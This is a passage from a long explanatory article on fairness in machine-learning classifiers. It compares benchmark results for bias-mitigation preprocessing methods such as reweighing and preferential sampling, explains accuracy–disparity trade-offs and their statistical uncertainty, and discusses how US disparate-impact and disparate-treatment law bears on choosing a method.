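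Schelter and colleagues suspect that the untuned classifiers caused much of this variation. Tuning seems to help, but it can't remove the noise that comes from small groups. If a German credit test set has 300 people, 60 of them in the smaller group, and the classifier selects 70% of each group, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.5 points. The standard error of the parity gap is 6.6 points, so a 95% interval extends 13 points either way. A single test of that size can't distinguish a method that leaves a gap of five points from one that leaves ten. For the national income task in Folktables, which has far more data, Ding and colleagues give an interval for the gap of only 0.2 points either way.

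Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, divided German credit into ten parts for cross-validation in 10,000 different ways. The fairness results varied more than the accuracy did. They then estimated how likely it was that an apparent winner was really better. In one comparison on German credit, the first method was 73% accurate with a 5-point difference in true positive rates, and the second was 71% accurate with an 11-point difference. The first looks better in both respects, but the probability that it really was came to only 0.305. Two equally good methods would each have a chance of about one in four if accuracy and fairness varied independently, so this is hardly evidence at all. (They ignored differences too small to matter in practice, which lowers the figure a little.)

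Repeating the experiment reduces the luck of the split but doesn't add any people. The training sets in ten-fold cross-validation overlap heavily, so the ten results are correlated, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by dividing the counts of correct and incorrect predictions by

1 + (K − 1) × ρ,

where K is the number of parts and ρ is the correlation between their results. A common approximation sets ρ to 1/K. With ten parts the divisor is 1.9, so the 1,000 predictions on German credit are worth about 526 independent ones.

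Significance tests need the same caution. Chen and colleagues compare methods over 50 random splits with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another. Because all 50 splits reuse the same records, a significant result means that the difference is larger than the variation between splits would explain, but not that it would appear in a new sample of people.

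How the data is prepared can shift the results as much as how it is split. Friedler and colleagues ran feature repair with race recorded in full and again with only "white" and "not white". With support vector machines, accuracy was consistently higher on the two-category version, perhaps because each group contained more people for the repair to use. The other classifiers were about equally accurate on both. Friedler and colleagues advise researchers to report results for more than one plausible way of preparing the data. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark, attributes conflicting results in the literature to inconsistent preparation and splitting, and uses a single procedure for all its methods. That makes its comparisons fair, but it can't show whether they would hold under a different procedure.

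### Reading a Pareto frontier

Most methods have a strength setting, such as λ in feature repair or d in PARDS. Running a method at many strengths gives points on a chart of accuracy against disparity. Each point on the Pareto frontier shows the highest accuracy the method reached at that level of disparity or lower.

One result from each method is seldom enough to choose between them. In the 200-applicant example, half repair leaves a gap of 15 points with an accuracy of 72.7%, while selecting 18 extra group B applicants by lottery leaves a gap of 12 points with an accuracy of 72.1%. Half repair is more accurate but the lottery is fairer, so neither is better on both measures. Stopping the lottery at a gap of 15 points gives an accuracy of 72.9%, and strengthening the repair until the gap is 12 points gives 71.9%. The lottery is therefore slightly more accurate at both gaps.

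If a method produced only a few points, it is reasonable to connect neighbouring points with straight lines, provided that random decisions are acceptable. Using one point's classifier for a random half of the applicants and its neighbour's for the rest gives results halfway between the two, on average.

Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors in the literature, which are comparing methods at different levels of disparity and comparing methods built on different classifiers. If one team applies its method to gradient boosting and another applies its own to logistic regression, the first method's frontier may be higher only because gradient boosting predicts better. The simplest remedy is to run both methods on both classifiers. Cruz and Hardt also devised a way to adjust for the difference, called unprocessing.

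The number of attempts also matters, because a method with 1,000 tries will have more lucky points than one with 50. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each combination of method and classifier. To keep luck out of the frontier, it is best to pick the points by their validation results and then plot the same models' test results. Some of them will no longer be on the frontier, and the drop from validation to test results roughly shows how much of the apparent advantage was chance.

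## What the benchmark comparisons found

No preprocessing method has ranked first in every benchmark, and some did well in one study and badly in another. The rankings depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

### Reweighing and the other preprocessing methods

Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks, each pairing one of five datasets with one protected attribute, such as Census Income with sex. Five of the methods only preprocess the data: reweighing, feature repair, optimised preprocessing, learned fair representations and Fair-SMOTE. For each task they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks, and repeated everything on 50 random splits. They measured performance in 11 ways and fairness in four: the parity gap, the gap in true positive rates, the average of the gaps in true and false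 positive rates, and the gap in overall error rates.

Performance fell significantly in 53% of scenarios, and fairness improved significantly in 46%. In 25% of cases, counting each run separately, both got worse. The results varied widely by measure. Accuracy fell in 66% of scenarios, while the least affected performance measure fell in 42%. The parity gap shrank in 59%, but the gap in error rates shrank in only 24%.

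The preprocessing methods also differed a lot. Reweighing significantly lowered performance in 27% of scenarios, the fewest of any method, and caused a large drop in only 10%. Learned fair representations caused a large drop in 89% of scenarios but improved fairness in 71%, more than any other method. Reweighing, feature repair and optimised preprocessing each improved fairness in more than half of the scenarios, but Fair-SMOTE did not.

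The table shows each method's average rank among the 17, where 1 is best, and how often it achieved the best trade-off between performance and fairness.

| Method | Rank for accuracy | Rank for parity gap | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 5 | 13% |
| Feature repair | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Optimised preprocessing | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Learned fair representations | 14 | 2 | 10% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 9 | 10 | 6% |

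Chen and colleagues judged the trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance with Fairea, which compares each method with random replacement of predictions. Reweighing either improved both measures or beat random replacement in 77% of cases, the highest share among the 17 methods, and worsened both in 12%. But it seldom had the best trade-off in a scenario, while Fairway had the best most often, in 30% of scenarios. Fairway is only partly a preprocessing method, because it removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the classifier for accuracy and fairness together.

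Chen and colleagues count the best trade-offs using a questionable rule that ranks any method that improves both measures above any method that loses some performance. A method that narrows the gap by 0.1 points and adds 0.1 points of accuracy would therefore beat one that closes a 15-point gap and loses one point of accuracy. This may favor feature repair, which preserved accuracy well but had an average rank of only 8 for reducing the parity gap.

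Optimised preprocessing had the most uneven results. It achieved the best trade-off in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute and 48% with race, but in no scenarios on the Census Income or German credit datasets.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested three of the same preprocessing methods in a harder setting. They used Census Income, COMPAS, income data from Utah and an artificial dataset, with three learners and 20 random seeds. They trained some classifiers on the original records and others on synthetic records made with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the output. They tried 12 levels of privacy and tested every classifier on original records.

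Their ranking of the preprocessing methods applies to classifiers trained on the synthetic records. Reweighing was the steadiest. It reliably reduced the parity gap and lost less accuracy than the other preprocessing methods that reduced it, but it did little for the gap in true positive rates. Feature repair gave almost the same results as no fairness method at all. Learned fair representations often brought the parity gap close to zero, but accuracy fell substantially. On COMPAS they sometimes left only one class in the training labels, which made it impossible to train a classifier. (Oldfield and colleagues had seen the same method give everyone in German credit a favourable label.)

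Reweighing produced less accurate classifiers from synthetic data than from the original data, so the noise added for privacy accounts for some of the loss. A weaker privacy guarantee, which requires less noise, made all the classifiers more accurate but hardly changed how the preprocessing methods compared.

Reweighing did well on both Chen and colleagues' real data and noisy synthetic data. Feature repair looked good in the first study but nearly useless in the second.

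### Preprocessing against separate thresholds

Cruz and Hardt tested whether any method could beat an ordinary classifier with a separate threshold for each group. They used a medical survey and the five Folktables tasks, running each task once with two racial groups and once with four. In each of the 11 settings, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method.

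The measure of unfairness in these comparisons was the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rates or false positive rates. This "violation" is zero under equalised odds.

Their comparison uses unprocessing to put models with different violations and different learners on an equal footing. It has five steps:

1. Take each trained model, with or without a fairness method, and keep its scores but discard its decisions.
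2. Use the validation set to find the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This is unprocessing, and it shows how accurate the model could be without a fairness constraint.
3. Choose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Using that model's scores, find the most accurate thresholds that keep the violation below a limit. Repeat this for a range of limits, in steps of one percentage point.
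5. Compare the results on the test set with those of all the original models.

In the 200-applicant example, the degree rule is 77% accurate with a violation of 20 points, and half repair of the degree feature is 72.7% accurate with a violation of 6.6 points. Unprocessing doesn't improve half repair, because the repair deleted some real degrees and added some false ones, and no choice of thresholds can recover the lost information. Its accuracy stays at 72.7%, below the degree rule's 77%, so step 3 selects the scores behind the degree rule. Post-processing those scores to a violation of 6.6 points gives an accuracy of 72.9%, slightly better than half repair.

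Reweighing behaves differently. In the version with an interview score, it moved 20 borderline applicants from group B above the threshold, which lowered accuracy from 77% to 76%. Unprocessing moves them back below the threshold and restores accuracy to 77%, because reweighing changed which applicants the classifier accepted but not how the scores ranked applicants within each group.

In all 11 settings, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within the margin of error. Both preprocessing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could achieve a small violation only with a steep loss of accuracy. The correlation remover, which adjusts the features so that they no longer correlate with the protected attribute, also gave unimpressive trade-offs.

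Even so, gradient boosting with the correlation remover was the most accurate model after unprocessing on two of the five four-group tasks (commuting time and employment). Preprocessing had helped there by producing better scores, and separate thresholds then reduced the violation. I would not read much into this advantage, because the winner was the best of 1,000 models.

Cruz and Hardt expected separate thresholds to perform best. An earlier theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro implies that if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, applying the best thresholds to those scores gives a classifier close to the best possible under equalised odds. There are known counterexamples for some other measures of error, but they don't seem to have affected the results on these datasets.

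The result has important limits for disparate impact. Equalised odds is a different goal from equal selection rates, although Menon and Williamson's formulas also lead to separate thresholds for the latter. Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing, resampling, massaging or feature repair. Most importantly, an organisation that needs a group-blind classifier can't use separate thresholds.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured how far each classifier was from perfect performance with no gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, using both the parity gap in selection rates and the gap in true positive rates. On synthetic data, the best post-processing method was closer to perfect than the best preprocessing method in 73% of 11,088 comparisons. The average difference was only 0.02, so preprocessing was often competitive. Post-processing could also use extra original records to set its adjustments, but replacing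 these with synthetic records did not change the conclusion.

### Preferential sampling and true positive rates

None of those three studies included preferential sampling, which had done well in Kamiran and Calders's experiments. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) compared it with reweighing and uniform sampling on Census Income and four credit datasets. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on each dataset, for 15 combinations of dataset and learner. They treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable for selection rates and for true positive rates. The table gives the number of acceptable results.

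| Method | Selection rates | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Reweighing | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Uniform sampling | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Preferential sampling | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Preferential sampling equalised selection rates much better than reweighing did. On Census Income with gradient boosting, the disparate impact ratio was 0.33 without preprocessing, 0.56 with reweighing and 1.07 with preferential sampling. With reweighing, the ratio stayed below 0.8 on that dataset for all three learners.

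The same change made the true positive rates much less equal. High-earning women were 0.92 times as likely to be selected as high-earning men without preprocessing, and 1.70 times as likely with preferential sampling. A much smaller share of women than men in these data are high earners, so selecting the same share of each group means selecting a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. Preferential sampling therefore made the classifier less fair by the standard of equal opportunity.

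Cavus and Yardimci mainly studied recourse, meaning what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision. They searched for the smallest change in each rejected person's features that would reverse the rejection, and checked whether the disadvantaged group needed larger changes. They conclude that preferential sampling worked well for both selection rates and recourse, while reweighing made recourse more unequal. The recourse evidence is weaker because they examined at most 50 rejected people per group for each model, and in German credit only 14 in one group and 22 in the other.

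### Changing the group column

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose correlation tuning in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*. In the training data, the method records some people from the advantaged group who have favourable labels as members of the disadvantaged group. It leaves labels and other features unchanged.

The simple version does this until group and label are uncorrelated. In the 200-applicant example, the number of people to move is

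(suitable in A × unsuitable in B − unsuitable in A × suitable in B) / all unsuitable people,

which is (60 × 60 − 40 × 40) / 100 = 20. Group A then has 40 suitable and 40 unsuitable people, and group B has 60 of each. A second version searches for the number that gives the best combined score for performance and fairness.

This can work only if the classifier uses group membership. A group-blind classifier does not use the one column that changed, so it learns the same rule as before. In this example, even a classifier that uses the column would keep the degree rule. If the 20 people are chosen at random, the share of suitable people among group B applicants without degrees rises from 23% to 27%, which is still far below 50%.

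Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks from five datasets, with six learners and 20 random splits. These are the average changes in the parity gap for the preprocessing methods:

| Method | Change in parity gap |
|---|---|
| Correlation tuning, simple | −5.4 points |
| Correlation tuning, with search | −4.9 points |
| LTDD | −3.0 points |
| FairGenerate | −2.6 points |
| Fair-SMOTE | −1.7 points |

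LTDD removes the parts of the features that are associated with the protected attribute, while FairGenerate, like Fair-SMOTE, creates synthetic records. Correlation tuning with search cut the gap on Census Income from 18 to 9 points and lowered accuracy from 85% to 84%, with sex as the protected attribute and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) as the learner.

When Xiao and colleagues used the synthetic-record methods to correct for one protected attribute, the parity gap for the other roughly doubled on average. With correlation tuning, it changed by less than 1%. The simple version also added almost no computing time. Twenty runs of logistic regression on Census Income took about 4 seconds with it and 196 seconds with Fair-SMOTE.

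Xiao and colleagues tested their own method, so a second comparison is useful. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight conventional fairness methods, including correlation tuning. It isn't an independent replication, because Ying Xiao and Jie Zhang worked on both papers. The figures below are averages over four learners and three random splits, with sex as the protected attribute.

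| Method | Census Income gap | Census Income accuracy | COMPAS gap | COMPAS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 points | 84.9% | 28.4 points | 64.6% |
| Correlation tuning | 13.3 points | 84.5% | 6.0 points | 65.1% |
| LTDD | 13.3 points | 84.4% | 7.3 points | 65.2% |
| FairMask | 17.6 points | 84.9% | 14.2 points | 64.5% |

Correlation tuning removed most of the gap on COMPAS but only about a quarter of it on Census Income, where LTDD did just as well. FairMask replaces each new person's protected attribute with a value predicted from their other features. Li and colleagues class it as preprocessing, but Xiao and colleagues class it as post-processing, which is one reason comparisons between categories of methods can be confusing.

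### Language models and image classifiers

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether large language models could replace conventional classifiers for decisions based on tables. They turned each person's record into a sentence and asked GPT-4o-mini for a prediction, usually after showing it 16 labelled examples. They tried eight ways of choosing or altering the examples to make the predictions fairer.

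Across six tasks, conventional methods had an average parity gap 48% smaller than that of the language models, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. Li and colleagues repeated the test on Census Income with four stronger models, including GPT-5, and reached the same conclusion. With sex as the protected attribute, the stronger models averaged 76.6% accuracy and a parity gap of 21 points, compared with 83.4% and 10.8 points for the conventional methods. None of these language models is current, so newer ones may do better.

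Sixteen examples are very few compared with a full training set. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further, on all the training records. This raised accuracy on Census Income to 87.1%, with a gap of 16.8 points between men and women. They then preprocessed the records before fine-tuning:

- Correlation tuning left accuracy at 87.1% and reduced the gap only to 16.1 points. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, it reduced the gap from 43.2 to 11.7 points.
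- LTDD reduced the Census Income gap to 1.7 points, but accuracy fell to 78.7%, not far above the 76% or so from labelling everyone a low earner.

Preprocessing can therefore work with a fine-tuned language model, but the results vary as much as they do with conventional learners. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took about an hour for each task and method. It was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons.

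For images, the most useful change to the training data may be one that ignores group membership. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared resampling, data augmentation and a range of fairness algorithms on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and skin lesions. Augmentation creates altered versions of the training images, for example by rotating them or blending two together.

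Tan and colleagues first tuned an ordinary classifier carefully, choosing the version that came closest to the best accuracy observed for each group. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not significantly outperform it. Augmentation often improved both fairness and accuracy, and Tan and colleagues recommend trying it before anything more complicated.

This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about disparate impact. When Tan and colleagues chose between models, they looked at the gap in accuracy between groups. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes in every group can narrow that gap while still selecting people from each group at very different rates. Augmentation also has no obvious equivalent for tabular data, where rotating a record makes no sense and blending two records raises the same problems as SMOTE.

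### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of fairness measure. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of 17 methods, learned fair representations had the best average rank on the parity gap (2) but an average rank of 15 on the gap in error rates. The measure also mattered for a post-processing method that changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues set it to reduce the parity gap. It worsened both fairness and accuracy in 1.3% of runs when they measured fairness by the parity gap, but in 22.6% when they used the average gap in true and false positive rates.

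Methods with similar names can also work differently. Post-processing for equalised odds was among the methods that most often lowered performance in Chen and colleagues' study, yet no method beat it in Cruz and Hardt's. Chen and colleagues used a version that changes final decisions with certain probabilities. Cruz and Hardt instead moved thresholds on the scores, an approach that Kamiran and Calders had also found to work better than random reversals.

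Differences in how the features were prepared probably explain much of the disagreement about feature repair. Angelozzi and Arcolezi say it performed poorly because their data did not meet its requirements. They had grouped ages into five-year bands and working hours into 20-hour bands, and turned categories such as occupation into numbers. Feature repair relies on people's ranks within their group, and those ranks carry little information when many people share the same value or when the order of the values is arbitrary.

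Differences in features may also explain why correlation tuning did so much better on Census Income in its first test. With roughly the same four types of learner, Xiao and colleagues cut the gap between men and women from about 17 points to 6.5, while Li and colleagues cut it from 18.1 to 13.3. Xiao and colleagues used a version of the dataset with only seven features. Li and colleagues' classifiers were about two points more accurate before any correction, which suggests they had more information. That information may have included more proxies for sex, which correlation tuning does not change.

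The learner can change the result even when the data are the same. In Cavus and Yardimci's experiment on the Taiwanese credit data, reweighing raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.57 to 0.78 with logistic regression but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.67 with a random forest. Tuning can matter as much as the learner. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a fairness method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues used default settings for their conventional learners, whereas Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for each combination.

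A balanced test set can also hide a disparity. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier studies of language models had reported good results on balanced test sets, which have equal numbers of people from each combination of group and label. On Census Income, the average gap between men and women was 7.4 points on a balanced test set and 16.2 points on one with the natural proportions. Balancing removes the difference in base rates, which causes much of the inequality in selection rates in practice.

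### Which methods to try first

If an organisation is allowed to use group membership in its decisions, separate thresholds for each group, applied to the most accurate available scores, are the best starting point. Cruz and Hardt's experiments support this for equalised odds, and the theory supports it for selection rates. The organisation can also apply these thresholds after preprocessing, if preprocessing happens to improve the scores.

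For preprocessing alone, the evidence suggests roughly this order when the goal is equal selection rates:

1. Preferential sampling gets closest to equal rates. Kamiran and Calders also found that it worked with a group-blind classifier, although most of the newer evidence comes from a single study.
2. Reweighing often leaves part of the gap, but it rarely does much damage and has the most evidence behind it. It is the safer choice when the labels near the decision boundary are noisy.
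3. Correlation tuning and LTDD look promising on COMPAS and less so on Census Income. Correlation tuning is useless for a group-blind classifier.
4. Feature repair can work well with ordered, detailed features, but the organisation has to know new applicants' groups in order to repair their data.
5. Optimised preprocessing is worth trying only with a few features.
6. Fair-SMOTE is a poor choice for equal selection rates, because it is slow, reduces the parity gap less than its rivals and can widen the gap for other protected attributes.
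7. Learned fair representations come last unless near-equal rates are worth a large loss of accuracy.

The ranking below second place is uncertain because no study has compared all eight methods on the same data. Massaging is missing from the list because none of the newer benchmarks tested it, though it did about as well as preferential sampling in Kamiran and Calders's original experiments.

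## Choosing how far to reduce the disparity

Someone still has to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, and the choice depends on how serious the mistakes are, who gains and loses, and what the law allows.

### Setting a limit

An organisation can set a limit on the disparity, such as a ratio of at least 0.8, and take the most accurate classifier that meets it. Or it can limit the loss of accuracy and take the classifier with the smallest disparity.

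In the interview-score version of the 200-applicant example, the employer closes the gap by selecting extra group B applicants without degrees, starting with the 20 borderline ones. These are the expected results if the employer can use group membership:

| Extra selections | Parity gap | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 0.50 | 77.0% |
| 10 | 20 points | 0.67 | 76.5% |
| 18 | 12 points | 0.80 | 76.1% |
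| 20 | 10 points | 0.83 | 76.0% |
| 25 | 5 points | 0.92 | 74.2% |
| 30 | 0 points | 1.00 | 72.4% |

A ratio limit of 0.8 leads to 18 extra selections and a loss limit of one point leads to 20, so the two approaches nearly agree here. The frontier bends at 20 extra selections. Reducing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.05 points before the bend and by 0.36 points after it. An employer who cares about the disparity at all should probably go as far as the bend, but needs a stronger reason to go further.

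Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Consider the Alternatives*, turn this kind of reasoning into a rule. The organisation chooses an exchange rate γ, the number of points of disparity it considers equal to one point of accuracy. It rejects a classifier if some alternative removes more than γ points of disparity for each point of accuracy lost. In the table, any γ between about 2.8 and 20 leads to 20 extra selections, so people who disagree about the exchange rate can still agree on the classifier.

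The direction of the disparity matters in this rule. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one favours group A by ten points and the other favours group B by ten points. An organisation that looked only at the size of the gap could defend either one. Rothblum and Yona's rule disqualifies both, because members of the group that loses out can point to an equally accurate classifier that treats them better.

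The rule can also lead to a classifier that is much less accurate than the best one. A limit on the loss would prevent this, but Rothblum and Yona consider it an advantage when the data are so biased that every accurate classifier is very unfair. They developed the rule for differences in errors among people with favourable labels, but the same reasoning applies to differences in selection rates.

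Whatever the limit, the organisation needs to leave a margin for chance. With 100 people in each group and true selection rates of 60% and 48%, the ratio of the selection rates in a new batch of applicants could easily fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1. A classifier that only just reaches 0.8 on the validation data will fall below it in about half of new batches.

### What the mistakes cost

Wrong selections and wrong rejections are seldom equally bad, but accuracy counts them equally. In the original version of the example, selecting 30 group B applicants without degrees at random adds 23.1 wrong selections and prevents 6.9 wrong rejections. If missing a suitable applicant is twice as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, the plan's net harm is equivalent to 9.4 wasted interviews, compared with 16.3 when the two mistakes count equally.

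If missing a suitable applicant costs at least about 2.9 times as much as a wasted interview, the cheapest group-blind policy is to interview all 200 people, which eliminates the disparity. In a final hiring decision, a bad hire may cost more than missing a suitable applicant. An organisation should therefore estimate these costs before deciding that a fairer classifier is too expensive.

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, did this for lending, using seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 records and comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. They assumed that a lender earns 26.64 cents in interest on each euro lent to a customer who repays, and loses an average of 27.5 cents on each euro lent to one who defaults. In their model, the lender loses nothing in 55% of defaults, the whole loan in 10%, and part of it in the rest.

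The table shows the average change in profit for some of the methods, compared with a model trained without any fairness method, and how much each method reduced the gaps in selection rates and error rates.

| Method | Change in profit | Cut in selection-rate gap | Cut in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23.0% | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| Feature repair | −10.6% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Prejudice remover | −4.3% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
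| Reject option classification | −30.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | −59.7% | 25.8% | −11.1% |

The prejudice remover is an in-processing method that penalises predictions for carrying information about group membership. Reject option classification changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. This version of reweighing resampled the training data according to the weights, so some of its accuracy loss may come from discarded records.

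Reweighing lowered AUC, a standard measure of prediction, by only 3.2% but lowered profit by 23%. A small drop in AUC can therefore accompany a large drop in profit. However, the profit formula is questionable because it counts the loss from refusing a good customer twice. Kozodoi and colleagues leave out the interest and also subtract the same amount as an opportunity cost. This exaggerates the loss of profit from methods that turn away more good customers.

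These averages also don't show the cheaper combinations. Kozodoi and colleagues drew a frontier for each dataset and found that lenders could bring the error-rate gap below 20 points by giving up an average of 4.91% of their profit, while eliminating the gap cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply.

A 20-point gap is a lenient standard for "reasonable," though. The degree rule in the 200-applicant example has an error-rate gap of 20 points by the study's measure, and it selects group A at twice the rate of group B. The study provides stronger evidence that closing the last part of the gap is expensive than that lenders can reach a fair result cheaply.

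A loan that an applicant can't repay also harms the applicant, who ends up in debt and may find it harder to borrow later. Kozodoi and colleagues prefer equal error rates to equal approval rates in lending because equal approval rates could lead to more of these defaults in the poorer group. They accept that this argument doesn't apply where one outcome is always better for the applicant, such as admission to a college. In their experiments the choice made little practical difference, because the two measures ranked the models almost identically.

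### Who gains and who loses

A gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group does better, the advantaged group does worse, or both. Studies on image and text data have often found "levelling down", in which a fairness method makes predictions worse for every group, but most of all for the advantaged group.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in tabular data by testing eight methods on 44 tasks built from Census Income, COMPAS, German credit, Bank and MEPS. Of these tasks, 32 involved one protected attribute and 12 involved two.

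They did not find levelling down. On the tasks with one attribute, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose strongly in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the method, while the advantaged group's rate fell strongly in 31.3% to 62.5%. True positive rates followed the same pattern. Methods that improved fairness more tended to produce larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the advantaged group.

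"Strongly" can be misleading here. Chen and colleagues used a measure of how consistently the 20 runs with a method differed from the 20 runs without it, so a small change can count as strong if it happens nearly every time. The average changes in selection rate were modest:

| Method | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −4.3 points | +3.6 points |
| LTDD | −3.3 points | +3.1 points |
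| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 points | +4.9 points |

These are percentages of each group, so the number of people who gain can differ a lot from the number who lose. In the Census Income data, which has twice as many men as women, a one-point fall for men affects twice as many people as a one-point rise for women.

On the tasks with two attributes, such as sex and race, Chen and colleagues ranked the four resulting groups by how often they had favourable labels. The lowest group's selection rate rose significantly in 57 of 84 cases and fell in 4. The highest group's rate fell in 41 and rose in 15. The second-highest group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25, so its members could gain or lose depending on the method.

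Chen and colleagues tried to help the disadvantaged group without taking anything from the advantaged group. They started with MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. Their variant, MirrorFairU, uses the combined predictions only for the disadvantaged group and keeps the ordinary model's predictions for everyone else.

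Compared with MirrorFair, the variant selected significantly more of the advantaged group in 19 of the 32 single-attribute tasks and fewer in one. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks, better in two and worse in two. The parity gap was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, which is unsurprising because the advantaged group no longer lost selections.

The variant works by selecting more people. It raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as a marginal increase of about 1% in resources, but an organisation that currently uses no fairness method would see the full 3.3-point increase, or 330 more loans or interviews per 10,000 applicants.

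This can't work when the number of places is fixed, because every extra person selected from one group displaces someone else. If the employer in the 200-applicant example can interview only 90 people, equalizing the rates means moving 15 places from group A to group B. MirrorFairU also treats applicants differently by group when it makes decisions, which may be illegal.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

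According to a summary by Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Rothblum and Yona, US courts approach the trade-off by asking in turn whether a practice has a disparate impact, whether there is a business justification for it, and whether a less discriminatory practice could achieve the same result. Congress added these steps to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes.

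Suppose a rejected applicant from group B sues the employer over the degree rule. The applicant first has to show that the rule causes a disparate impact, and a ratio of 0.5 is good evidence. The employer can then defend the rule by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In the example, 80% of the applicants with degrees are suitable, which helps the employer if the recruiter's verdicts are reliable. But the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

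The size of the accuracy loss matters most at this last step. An employer would find it hard to justify refusing an alternative that is just as accurate, but one that lowers accuracy by ten points may not meet the employer's needs. The statute sets no fixed limit, so cases in between are open to argument. Adding the 18 borderline applicants lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, but with 200 applicants the standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points, so the employer would struggle to prove from these records that the alternative is less accurate.

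An alternative doesn't have to lower accuracy. Accuracy depends on the total number of mistakes, and two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose the 200 applicants had also taken a short work-sample test, and the employer could select everyone who passed it instead of everyone with a degree:

| Rule | Suitable selected, A | Unsuitable selected, A | Suitable selected, B | Unsuitable selected, B | Ratio | Accuracy |
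|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 0.50 | 77% |
| Work sample | 40 | 9 | 32 | 9 | 0.84 | 77% |

Both rules select 90 people and make 46 mistakes, but the rule that uses the work sample misses fewer suitable people from group B. An employer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either rule.

Rothblum and Yona use a similar comparison to explain why the size of a disparity isn't enough to show that a classifier is unfair. In one example, a classifier is perfect for one group and wrong half the time for the other. Using it is plainly unfair because an alternative has equal error rates and is more accurate overall. In the other example, the disparity is just as large, but the only alternative with equal error rates makes a huge number of errors. They suggest that the organisation should then look for better features or a wider range of models.

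Models trained with different features, settings or random starting points can have similar accuracy but different disparities. A sensible approach is to train many models, keep those whose validation accuracy is close to the best, pick the one with the smallest disparity, and measure its disparity again on the test set.

### The risk of disparate treatment

An organisation that tries to avoid disparate impact can break the law against disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. This was the issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which arose from promotion exams that New Haven held for firefighters in 2003. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had expected promotion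 sued.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters in 2009. It held that an employer can discard test results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Unequal pass rates weren't enough, even though the ratios were far below 0.8. The city also needed evidence that the exams weren't related to the job, or that an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative existed.

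The 1991 amendments to Title VII also forbid employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds, which did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, are therefore a poor choice for hiring in the US. Feature repair is risky because it also uses new applicants' group membership.

Reweighing and resampling are easier to defend if the resulting classifier is group-blind, because everyone then faces the same rule. Nobody loses the result of a test they have already taken, as people did in New Haven. In *Ricci*, the Court also accepted that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a classifier resembles designing a test. An employer can also hardly look for a less discriminatory alternative without measuring how its options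 affect each group.

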